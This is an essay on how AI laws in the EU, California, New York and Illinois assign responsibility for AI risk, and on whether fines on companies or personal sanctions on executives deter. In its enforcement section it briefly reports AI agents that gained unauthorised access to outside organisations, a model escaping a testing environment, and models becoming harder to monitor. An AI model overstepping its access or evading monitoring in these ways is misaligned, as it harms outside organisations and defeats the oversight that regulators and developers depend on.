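# Corporate fines and personal sanctions in enforcing responsibility for AI risk

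## What must AI firms assign, and whom can the law punish?

Several governments now regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The European Union does so through the AI Act, a 2024 law, and a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a narrower law. Under all of these rules, a developer has to work out whether its models could cause severe harm and organise itself so that somebody is in charge of preventing it. The Code goes furthest, setting out in some detail which duties boards, executives and teams should hold, but the penalties fall on the company.

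Suppose a large developer appoints a head of risk, and its safety documents make her responsible for checking whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. The launch date is close, and she neglects the testing. The company releases the model, and the Commission later finds that the company neglected a risk it had a legal duty to assess. The Commission can fine the company, possibly hundreds of millions of euros, but the AI Act gives it no power to fine her or the chief executive who chose the launch date. The company decides whether either of them loses a job or a bonus.

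The AI Act calls a danger of this kind a *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build products on. The *provider* is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For advanced models, the provider is a company. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would carry the systemic-risk duties. However, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years.

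A *corporate fine* is a financial penalty on a company. A *personal sanction* is a penalty that a public authority or court imposes on an individual, such as a fine, a ban from office or imprisonment. Dismissal does not count as a personal sanction because an employer can impose it without a public authority.

### The Code's four responsibilities

The AI Act contains little about internal organisation. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not specify who in the company should do any of this. A recital, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of good risk management.

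The detail is in the Code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, devote one of the chapter's ten commitments to the allocation of responsibility. Companies that sign the Code, the signatories, promise under Measure 8.1 to define clear responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The measure lists four of them:

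- Oversight is the job of watching over the company's whole process for assessing and reducing systemic risk.
- Ownership is the job of managing the risks themselves, including the response when a serious incident happens.
- Support and monitoring is the job of helping the risk owners and checking on them.
- Assurance is the job of telling the board, or another independent body, whether the process is adequate.

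Signatories spread these responsibilities over up to five levels: the board or a comparable independent council, senior executives, operational teams and, where the company has them, internal auditors and external auditors. The allocation is to be "suitable" for the company's structure.

That wording leaves signatories a lot of discretion, so Measure 8.1 also contains something like a safe harbour. A signatory is presumed to have fulfilled the measure if it meets more specific conditions, as appropriate for the risks of its models. Under these conditions, it must assign oversight to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more suitable independent bodies. It must assign assurance to an identifiable party, such as a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function and, where appropriate, outside reviewers.

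Of the other two responsibilities, ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research and the head of product. These executives must have assigned lower-level responsibilities to operational managers in charge of particular research areas or products. In a complex company the result may be what the Code terms a "cascading responsibility structure", which is the source of the worry that blame will move down the hierarchy along with the duties. Support and monitoring goes to at least one other executive, say a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. Presumably, the people who build the model should own the risk because they know the most about the model and can change it, but they also gain from a launch, so somebody who does not run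 the launch should check their work. This is a version of the "three lines" model in corporate risk management, which separates risk-takers, risk monitors and auditors.

In the example above, the head of research or product owns the risk that the head of risk failed to check. The head of risk holds the support and monitoring role, and a board committee oversees both. So even a signatory that follows the Code fully will have several people doing different parts of the job, and no single person who answers for a given failure.

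Smaller companies get lighter conditions. For example, a single board member may take the oversight role, and the board itself can provide assurance by periodically assessing the process.

Measures 8.2 and 8.3 address the risk that a company will give someone a title without the means to do the job. Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of adequate staff, money, information and computing power to those who hold the responsibilities. Computing power is unusual in a corporate governance rule, but a safety team can't test a model without enough of it to run the model at scale. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to a "healthy risk culture". Its suggested indicators include staff who can challenge decisions about systemic risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns,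 and no retaliation against people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. These are examples, so a company could miss one or two without breaking the commitment.

Each signatory must describe the allocation in its safety framework, the document that sets out how the company handles systemic risk. It must give the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, unredacted access to the framework within five business days of approving it. At least every twelve months after placing a model on the market, the signatory must also review whether it has followed the framework and record any failures.

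### A duty on the firm and a duty on a person

The company, as signatory, makes all of these commitments to define responsibilities, ensure resources and promote a healthy culture. The head of risk promises the AI Office nothing. She owes her duties to her employer under her contract and, if she is also a director, to the company under company law. When she neglects them, the AI Office has a complaint only against the company, which in turn has a complaint against her.

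A duty can also fall on a person. In British banking, for instance, a senior manager answers individually to the regulator and can be fined for failing to take reasonable steps in his or her own area. The regulator can act against the manager even if the employer would prefer to let the matter drop, whereas under the Code the employer decides whether to pursue it.

A company that never appoints anyone to monitor systemic risk has plainly failed Measure 8.1. If it instead appoints a well-paid executive who does nothing, it has arguably met the assignment part of the measure but failed on the substance, because nobody assessed the risk. Either company may be in trouble with the Commission, but the idle executive's own regulatory position is the same as if she had never taken the post.

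The rules on incident reports follow the same pattern. After a serious incident, signatories must give the AI Office nine kinds of information, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The list does not include the name or position of the person responsible for the risk. This omission is defensible, since people report more freely when a report does not accuse anyone, and the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, it means the regulator receives information mostly about the model and the company's processes.

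The Code is also voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and a provider that does not sign has to show compliance with the Act in some other way. Even for a signatory, a breach of Measure 8.1 is not automatically a breach of the law. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but the Act does not require anyone to appoint a head of risk. A signatory that ignores the measure still weakens its main evidence that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission could then argue that a company with nobody in charge of risk was not really assessing and mitigating its risks. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company that has assigned every responsibility correctly can still be in breach of the Act.

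### What the Commission can do to a provider

Article 101 caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion faces a maximum fine of EUR 300 million. For a start-up with a turnover of EUR 50 million, the cap is the fixed EUR 15 million, or 30% of a year's revenue. These figures do not establish whether fines would deter a company that expects to earn far more from a launch.

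The Commission may fine the provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant rules of the Act, failed to answer a request for documents or information (or answered it misleadingly), failed to comply with a measure the Commission requested, or refused access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate. The last three concern the provider's dealings with the regulator and are probably easier to prove, since it is simple to establish that a provider didn't reply, while experts can argue for years over whether a risk assessment was adequate.

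Article 101 lets the Commission fine an AI company for infringements committed "intentionally or negligently", which implies that somebody inside the company knew or was careless. Fines under the EU's data protection law also depend on intention or negligence, and in the *Deutsche Wohnen* case of 2023 the Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company without first attributing the infringement to an identified individual or showing that the management knew of it. If the Court reads Article 101 the same way, which seems likely, the Commission could conclude a case against an AI company without establishing which executive failed.

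In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. Measure 8.1 has its most direct financial effect through those commitments. The article does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. The natural use is to reduce it for a company that kept its promises, but the Commission could conceivably treat a broken promise as evidence that the company knew what it ought to have done. The provider gets a hearing on the preliminary findings before any decision, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

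The Commission also has tools other than fines, and a developer may fear one of them more. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and request that a provider comply with its obligations or reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model taken off the market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company that depends on one family of models for its income, losing the European market for a few months could cost more than the fine.

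All of these powers apply to the provider, including the power to demand information. Employees or other people write the answer on the company's behalf, but if it is misleading, Article 101 exposes the company to the fine.

The AI Act therefore does not fine executives of these companies personally, although people commonly claim that it does. The words "director", "officer" and "manager" do not appear in Article 101. The Act's definition of a provider covers natural persons as well as companies, so the Commission could in principle fine an individual, but only one who had developed a model and put it on the market in their own name. The chief executive of a company that does this is not the provider, however firmly he or she controls the company. Individuals may still be liable under national criminal law or company law.

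### The three American state laws

The American laws require firms to assign less responsibility, and their penalties are much smaller. They follow a template set by California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check it.

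The governor signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, so older summaries, which give maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, describe a bill that is no longer the law.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", the Act's counterpart to the EU's systemic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model materially contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage,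 in a single incident. The framework must cover "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", but the Act does not list responsibilities, levels or posts. A developer could satisfy this requirement with something close to the Code's four-part scheme, or with a single committee.

New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement naming individuals as its first, second and third points of contact. They are responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the authorities, but the statute does not make them answerable for the model.

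| Law | What the developer must assign | Maximum penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Internal governance practices to implement its safety framework; no list of posts | $1 million per violation | The large developer |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | The same, plus three named contacts for official inquiries | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The large developer |
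| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | The same, plus named contacts; an outside auditor assesses internal controls every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The large developer |

Law firms that have compared the statutes agree on the penalties. DLA Piper (2026) gives $1 million as the maximum for a first violation in all three states, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois copied New York's higher maximum for repeat violations. For the smallest company these laws treat as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations. California does not expressly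 rule them out, and employees there can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting risks.

The state laws give internal assignments more force than the table suggests. In New York, a large developer commits a violation if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the framework requires the chief risk officer to approve every release and the company ships a model without that approval, the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous. Once a framework includes a voluntary promise, the state can enforce it against the company, so a cautious legal department may write vaguer frameworks.

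Illinois comes closest to an official check on whether the responsible people have any real power. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual independent audit as the part that California and New York lack. The audit must include an assessment of the developer's internal controls. An earlier text of the bill, the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, required the auditor to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. The word "empowerment" matters because it covers whether a risk officer can stop a launch or only write a memo. The same version required the lead auditor, an outsider, to personally sign a certification of the results, but it required no comparable signature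 from any executive of the developer.

New York and Illinois define a "frontier developer" as a person who trains a frontier model, and a "person" can be an individual. As in the EU, an individual could in theory have to pay, but only as the developer, and an individual with revenue above $500 million who trains such a model alone is not a realistic defendant. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The clause is probably aimed at users and outside attackers, but its wording does not stop a company from blaming one of its own employees.

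### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' obligations began to apply (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the regulator, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers and that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE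 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

By October attention had shifted to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations over the summer. The news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The AI Office had first looked at documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. The legal footing is less certain than the Commission's public statements suggest. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) also reported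 that lawyers contest the Act's reach. If the sceptics are right, a provider might avoid a fine for such incidents however badly it had managed the risk.

The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the reported questions concerns who inside either company was responsible for the risk, although a signatory of the Code should already have answered this in the framework it gave the AI Office.

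As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a fine under Article 101 or of a model withdrawn on the Commission's orders. The same newsletter carried an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the Act's further enforcement steps, from evaluations up to market removal and fines.

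## Can a fine on the company deter enough?

Because the Commission has not yet fined an AI developer, nobody can observe how providers respond to Article 101. Economists do have a standard way of reasoning about such threats. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in some other way. For a company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, this leads to a simple condition. A fine deters an infringement only if

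pF > G

where F is the fine, p is the probability that the authority detects the infringement and imposes the fine, and G is what the company gains by infringing. The product pF is the expected fine.

In an invented example, a provider has a worldwide turnover of EUR 20 billion, so Article 101 caps its fine at EUR 600 million. If it skips part of a risk assessment, it can release a model early and earn an extra EUR 1 billion. It puts its chance of being caught and fined at one in ten. The expected fine is therefore at most EUR 60 million, and the Commission would have to threaten a fine of EUR 10 billion to cancel out the gain. Even if the provider were certain to be caught and fined, the maximum fine would be EUR 400 million less than the gain.

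For any provider big enough that the percentage sets the cap, size doesn't affect this result, because the cap rises with turnover. Three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of sales. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine is at most 0.3% of turnover, or roughly one day of sales. So a provider that cares only about money would break the rules to gain anything worth more than that. The American caps are far lower. At the same odds, the $1 million maximum for a first violation gives an expected fine of $100,000, which the smallest company covered by the large-developer rules takes in within two hours. An attorney general could allege several violations at once, but it would take a great many to make the expected fine large relative to the company's sales.

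The AI Act has a higher cap, but it does not apply to the duties on general-purpose models. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, companies that engage in AI practices the Act bans face fines of up to 7% of turnover, which would be EUR 1.4 billion for the company in the example.

The example may be too gloomy. G is only the extra profit from breaking the rule. If a proper assessment would have delayed the release by three weeks, G is the value of those three weeks, not the model's lifetime revenue. The probability of detection also varies a lot between infringements. A provider that ignores a request for documents is almost certain to be caught, while one that runs a thin evaluation and describes it well may never be. A company can also lose customers over an infringement. On the other hand, three weeks may be worth a great deal in a close race. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals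 into Watchdogs*, argues that the first company to release a highly capable model could plausibly win a disproportionate market share and easier access to capital.

Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money by employing few inspectors and threatening enormous fines, because deterrence depends only on the expected fine, pF. Article 101 caps fines, so the AI Office cannot use this strategy. It can raise the expected fine only by catching more infringements, which requires staff who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one.

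### When the necessary fine is more than the company has

Legislators could raise the cap, but fines would soon be large enough to bankrupt the company, and raising them further would add no deterrence. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) called this the "deterrence trap". Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% chance of conviction. To offset that gain, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, which the company doesn't have. Courts can't threaten a corporation with prison, as they can an individual who is unable to pay.

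How often the deterrence trap arises depends on how easily companies can hide violations. Coffee thought economists were too reassured by the example of price-fixing, where dozens of firms and many employees know about the scheme and a new competitor may expose it. Knowledge of a safety violation can stay inside one firm, and because these violations tend to involve questions of judgment, the people responsible may not admit even to themselves that they are breaking the law. A neglected risk assessment for an AI model is much more like a safety violation than a cartel. However, Coffee was writing about American crimes that often require proof of intent, while negligence is enough under Article 101, which makes the regulator's job easier.

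For large AI developers, the legal cap limits fines long before the company's ability to pay does (the deterrence trap). A company with EUR 20 billion in turnover could presumably pay more than the EUR 600 million cap. It might not survive a fine of EUR 10 billion, half a year's turnover, and the harm would fall mostly on shareholders, staff and customers who had no part in the decision. Coffee called this the "overspill" problem and thought it was why judges are reluctant to impose severe fines even when the law allows them. If he was right, a higher statutory maximum would deter less than its size suggests, because companies would not expect the Commission to use it.

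The same limit on a company's wealth weakens civil liability, under which the company pays for the harm it causes instead of for breaking a rule. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that cannot pay the full amount for which a court finds them liable. Suppose an AI company has assets of $100 billion and its model could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A $300 million precaution would cut the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which reduces the expected harm to society by $1 billion. A court would hold the company liable for the full $1 trillion, but the company can lose only its $100 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million. The company therefore won't take the precaution, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost.

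Harm on that scale is easy to imagine. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any developer could pay, and notes that someone might use an AI system to deploy a worse virus.

### From the company's fine to the manager's own money

In practice, a manager makes the decisions that the example has so far attributed to the company. Suppose an executive owns 0.5% of the provider's shares. If the Commission imposes the full EUR 600 million fine, her shares lose about EUR 3 million in value. With a one-in-ten chance of that fine, her expected loss is EUR 300,000.

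Her shares give her 0.5% of any gain as well as any loss, so they align her interests with the company's profits and don't explain why she would take risks that are bad for it. She might take such risks for a reward that goes to her alone, such as a bonus for launching on time. Suppose an infringement is worth EUR 50 million to the company and the expected fine is EUR 60 million. The company loses EUR 10 million on average, of which she bears EUR 50,000. If launching by December earns her a bonus of EUR 200,000, she is better off going ahead. The fine may also arrive years later, when she has sold her shares and moved to another firm.

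Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, acknowledged this gap. They observed that managers of public companies bear much of the burden of preventing misconduct but don't directly bear the company's liability when misconduct happens. They still thought that such managers place considerable weight on profits, and concluded that the gap is a reason to consider extra incentives for managers rather than to redesign the company's liability. The gap is much smaller when a founder runs the company and owns a large part of it.

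### Why not leave discipline to the employer?

One objection to personal sanctions is that the state doesn't need to impose them if the fine on the company is large enough. The company will find the people responsible and cut their pay or dismiss them, and it knows far more than a regulator about who did what.

Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) worked out when this objection holds in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*. In their model, an environmental manager chooses how much care to take and the firm chooses how much to produce. If an accident happens, the damage depends on both choices. The state can fine the firm an amount F, the manager an amount G, or both. The best outcome for society balances the value of the output against production costs, the cost of care and the expected damage.

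They find that it may not matter whom the state fines. The state can fine the firm for the full damage and the manager nothing, or the reverse, and get the same care and the same output. When the state fines the firm, the firm writes a contract that lowers the manager's pay in line with the damage her carelessness would cause, so she has a reason to be careful. When the state fines the manager, she demands higher pay from a firm whose production exposes her to larger fines, which raises the firm's costs. Splitting the fine between them works equally well, provided that the parts add up to the full damage. If each paid the full amount, they would take excessive precautions.

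The result depends on strong assumptions. The employee's pay must respond to their conduct and to the firm's decisions, the firm must be free to adjust that pay far enough, the fine must be set at the right level, and both the firm and the employee must be able to pay. If one of the requirements on the employee's pay fails, the penalty that works best depends on which one.

| What the manager's pay can reflect | Penalty that produces the right care and output |
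|---|---|
| Her own care and the firm's decisions | A fine on either the firm or the manager |
| The firm's decisions, but not her care | A fine on the manager |
| Her care, but not the firm's decisions | A fine on the firm |
| Neither | Fines on both |

An AI developer's place in this table depends on what its board can observe. The board can easily check whether the head of risk ran a required evaluation, and can make her bonus depend on it, so for documented steps like this a sufficient fine on the company may deter enough on its own. The board will find it much harder to judge whether the evaluation was any good. Segerson and Tietenberg pointed out that environmental harm may appear only after the responsible employee has left, and that nobody may be able to trace it back to her. Both problems could easily arise with an AI system that many teams trained and tested. Where the quality of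 judgment matters, the model supports putting at least some of the penalty on the individual.

Relying on companies to discipline their own executives assumes that the fine on the company is large enough, and the cap in Article 101 means that it often won't be. A company that expects to gain EUR 1 billion and pay a EUR 60 million fine has no reason to discipline the executive who made the choice, and has a reason to promote her. Dismissals and pay cuts can't make up for a corporate fine that is too small, because a company disciplines its executives according to its own incentives.

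Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, found that discipline can fail even when the company pays for all of the harm and wants its staff to be careful. In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of damage. Its probability is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if he is careful, and being careful costs him $2,000 in effort. Care is worth that effort because it cuts the expected damage from $20,000 to $5,000. The firm's harshest penalty after an accident is to withhold his pay. To attract a careful employee, it must offer $32,323, which leaves him $30,000 on average after accounting for his effort and the 1% risk of losing his pay. But if he takes the job and is careless, he can expect $31,030. He is therefore careless, and the firm cannot prevent this even though it foresees it.

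Now suppose the state can also fine him $100,000 after an accident. The firm has to raise his pay to $33,333 to compensate for the risk. A careful employee still ends up with $30,000 on average, while a careless one now expects only $28,000, so he takes care. The firm also gains, because its total cost per employee, including liability for accidents, falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state reduces the firm's liability by the amount of the employee's fine.

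The state can do what the employer cannot because it has stronger means of collecting money. A person who faces jail for not paying a fine will use up savings and borrow from relatives, but few people go to jail for failing to pay a former employer. Dismissal is a weak threat if the employee can soon find another job, which is probably true of many senior AI researchers. Polinsky and Shavell added that employees who work in teams may expect to escape blame. They also concluded that making a company pay more than the full expected harm generally achieves nothing, because the company is already doing all it can to control its staff. They allowed an exception for cases where higher liability leads the firm to pay above-market wages, which make a job more painful to lose.

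In the example, a worker saves himself effort at his employer's expense. A decision to launch an under-tested model is more likely to come from senior people who think they are serving the company. The argument about the limits of dismissal still applies to them, but the assumption that the employer has good intentions may not.

Personal liability also has drawbacks, so legal economists do not recommend it everywhere. In his survey *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) observes that when an employee of a large enterprise causes serious harm, the enterprise in practice pays, while the employee risks a job and limited savings. This arrangement has advantages because a company can bear risk more easily than a person and may judge its employees' conduct more accurately than a court. Employees who fear personal ruin may also become overcautious.

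The case for personal liability gets stronger as the individual's wealth grows relative to the harm, so it is stronger for a rich founder than for a safety engineer. It is also stronger when those at fault run the company. Kraakman reports Arlen and Carney's argument about securities fraud that a fine on the company does little to deter top managers who lie to investors to save their own jobs, especially when bankruptcy is close and they have nothing left to protect. Managers of an AI start-up that will run out of money unless its next model succeeds are in a similar position, but they may be risking public safety as well as investors' money.

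Polinsky and Shavell also recommended different tests for company and employee liability. The company should pay whenever its activity causes harm, so that its prices reflect the harm. The employee should pay only if he failed to take the care that a court could reasonably demand. Because a careful employee then owes nothing, he has a stronger incentive to take care than if he were fined regardless. Laws that require managers to take *reasonable steps* have the same structure. If employees respond as the model predicts and courts make no mistakes, the state will rarely have to punish them. This matters most for prison, which burdens society as well as the prisoner.

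### Who pays a personal fine?

A fine on an executive does little to deter her if her employer covers it. The company can do this through *indemnification*, in which it pays the legal costs or penalties of its directors or staff, or through directors' and officers' insurance, which it usually buys for them. Suppose a regulator fines our executive EUR 1 million and the company reimburses her. The shareholders then bear the cost, and she bears EUR 5,000 of it through her 0.5% stake.

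A firm can compensate an employee for the risk of a fine without removing his incentive to be careful, if it raises his pay in advance rather than reimbursing him afterwards. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the employee keeps the raise whether or not there is an accident, but still loses $100,000 if there is one. If the firm instead promised to refund the fine, he would no longer bear it and would be careless again. A law meant to make executives feel a fine therefore has to forbid the refund, but it can leave salaries alone.

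Whether a company may reimburse an executive's fine depends on where it is incorporated. Delaware law lets a company cover an officer's fines if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was not harming the company's interests. For a criminal fine, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. An executive who rushed a launch for the company's benefit might well meet these conditions. Britain's Companies Act 2006 is stricter and bars companies from indemnifying their directors against criminal fines or regulatory penalties.

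Arlen and Kraakman noted that a company won't compensate employees for the risk of punishment for deliberate wrongs that don't benefit it. Conversely, it seems that if a corporate fine is too low to make an infringement unprofitable, the company will want to protect the people who commit it by refunding their fines. Weak corporate fines therefore undermine personal fines as well, unless the law bars indemnification.

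Experience with directors suggests that these protections are very effective. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found that outside directors of public companies, who oversee the managers without being managers themselves, have rarely paid anything out of their own pockets for failures of oversight, even in the United States, where lawsuits are common. When something threatened this arrangement, market and political forces restored it. They think the arrangement is defensible where directors care enough about their reputations. Although the paper is not about AI, the directors on a developer's risk committee, who hold the oversight responsibility under the Code of Practice, would have much the same role.

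The gap between rule and practice is wider in German law. According to Wagner's *Officers’ and Directors’ Liability Under German Law*, German managers are liable without limit for simple negligence and have to prove that they were diligent. But comprehensive insurance and systematic under-enforcement offset this severity so thoroughly that Wagner calls the regime a Potemkin village. A European legislator who copied the German rule for AI executives would also have to address the insurance.

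Insurance doesn't always weaken incentives to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, distinguished insurers who can observe how careful their customers are from those who cannot. Insurers who can observe care charge careless customers more, which gives those customers a reason to improve. When insurers can't observe care, insurance only makes carelessness cheaper. Insurers can probably check whether a company has a risk committee and an auditor, but they would struggle to judge an executive's decision about a new kind of model.

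Some sanctions stay with the individual whatever her contract provides. Nobody else can serve her prison sentence. She may also face *director disqualification*, an order that bars a person from directing or managing companies for a set period. The company can't reimburse her for this as it can for a fine, but it could partly compensate her with a generous severance payment or a consultancy, if the order allows one. A public finding that she personally neglected a serious risk is also hard to insure against, because it damages her reputation.

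### What a fine on the company does better

Corporate liability is still useful because serious failures often have no single culprit. One team may train a model on dangerous data, another may choose a weak test, and a manager may read the test as a clean result, each acting reasonably on what they knew. Kraakman discusses cases in which several employees' acts together amount to a wrong although none of them is individually culpable, and suggests thinking of the company's liability as liability for management's failure to supervise. Even when there is a culprit, identifying them may be extremely costly for an outsider. The company can investigate more cheaply, and it can reorganise the work even if it never finds the person.

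A fine on the company can also lead it to uncover violations by its staff, but only if the law rewards companies for monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman found that when a company is punished for every violation by its staff, however hard it tried to prevent them, monitoring can perversely increase its expected fines. Suppose a developer has ten violations a year, the regulator detects 10% of them, and each detected violation costs EUR 1 million. The developer's expected fines are EUR 1 million a year. It then starts to monitor its staff and cuts the number of violations to six. But the monitoring leaves records, so the regulator now detects 30% of violations, and the expected fines rise to EUR 1.8 million even though there are fewer violations.

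Arlen and Kraakman's remedy was a "composite regime", in which the law sets a high penalty and reduces it for companies that monitor their staff, investigate problems and report what they find. If the reduction is two-thirds, the developer's bill drops to EUR 600,000 and the monitoring becomes worthwhile. They argued that diligent companies should still face a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, because otherwise these companies would undertake too much risky activity. A standing reduction also makes a company's internal threats more believable, since employees know that their employer gains by reporting them.

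Article 101 contains a weak version of this idea, because the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine. But if even a diligent provider should pay more than the EUR 600 million cap, diligent and negligent providers should both be fined the maximum, which leaves no room to reward diligence. A low cap therefore weakens both the deterrent to negligence and the incentive for diligence.

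The Commission's power to take a model off the market partly makes up for the low cap. Suppose the provider with EUR 20 billion in turnover earns a quarter of it in the EU. Three months without European sales would cost it EUR 1.25 billion in revenue, about twice the maximum fine. Withdrawal also reduces the gain from infringing, since a company that launches a model early and then has to pull it earns little from the head start. But withdrawal causes overspill of its own, because European businesses that had built products on the model would lose it too. Their complaints would probably make the Commission hesitate.

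### Proposals for stronger company-level liability

Some reforms would still target the company but make it pay more. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill for *strict liability*, meaning liability without proof of negligence or a defect. It treats developing frontier AI the way lawmakers treat blasting or storing explosives. The bill would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only to catastrophic harm: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue directly, and any contract requiring a customer to cover the developer's liability would be void. A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable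 catastrophic harm from anyone's use of them.

Strict liability would make a developer more likely to pay for the harm it causes, because under this bill victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, which is hard to prove when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. It would also remove the problem of a fixed cap, because the developer would owe the full amount of the harm. It would do nothing about the judgment-proof problem, which is worst for the disasters the bill covers. A developer that skipped its safety tests but caused no harm would also owe nothing under the bill, whereas the Commission can fine a provider for inadequate testing before anyone gets hurt. The two approaches would work better together than alone.

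Friedman proposes *shared residual liability* to address the judgment-proof problem. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman models this on American state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay an insolvent competitor's claims. A formula would set each developer's share according to its estimated risk, using inputs such as its computing power and AI revenue. Because every company could have to pay for its rivals' recklessness, Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety techniques and perhaps set up a mutual insurer.

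The idea is ingenious, but the company that causes the catastrophe can still lose only what it owns. Any extra caution would have to come from pressure by its rivals, who may not be able to see inside its laboratory and may break competition law if they coordinate too closely. If the formula based a developer's share on computing power and revenue alone, the developer could lower its share by being smaller but not by being more careful. Friedman doesn't claim that the scheme would eliminate catastrophic risk. Even the industry's combined wealth might not cover a loss of $16 trillion.

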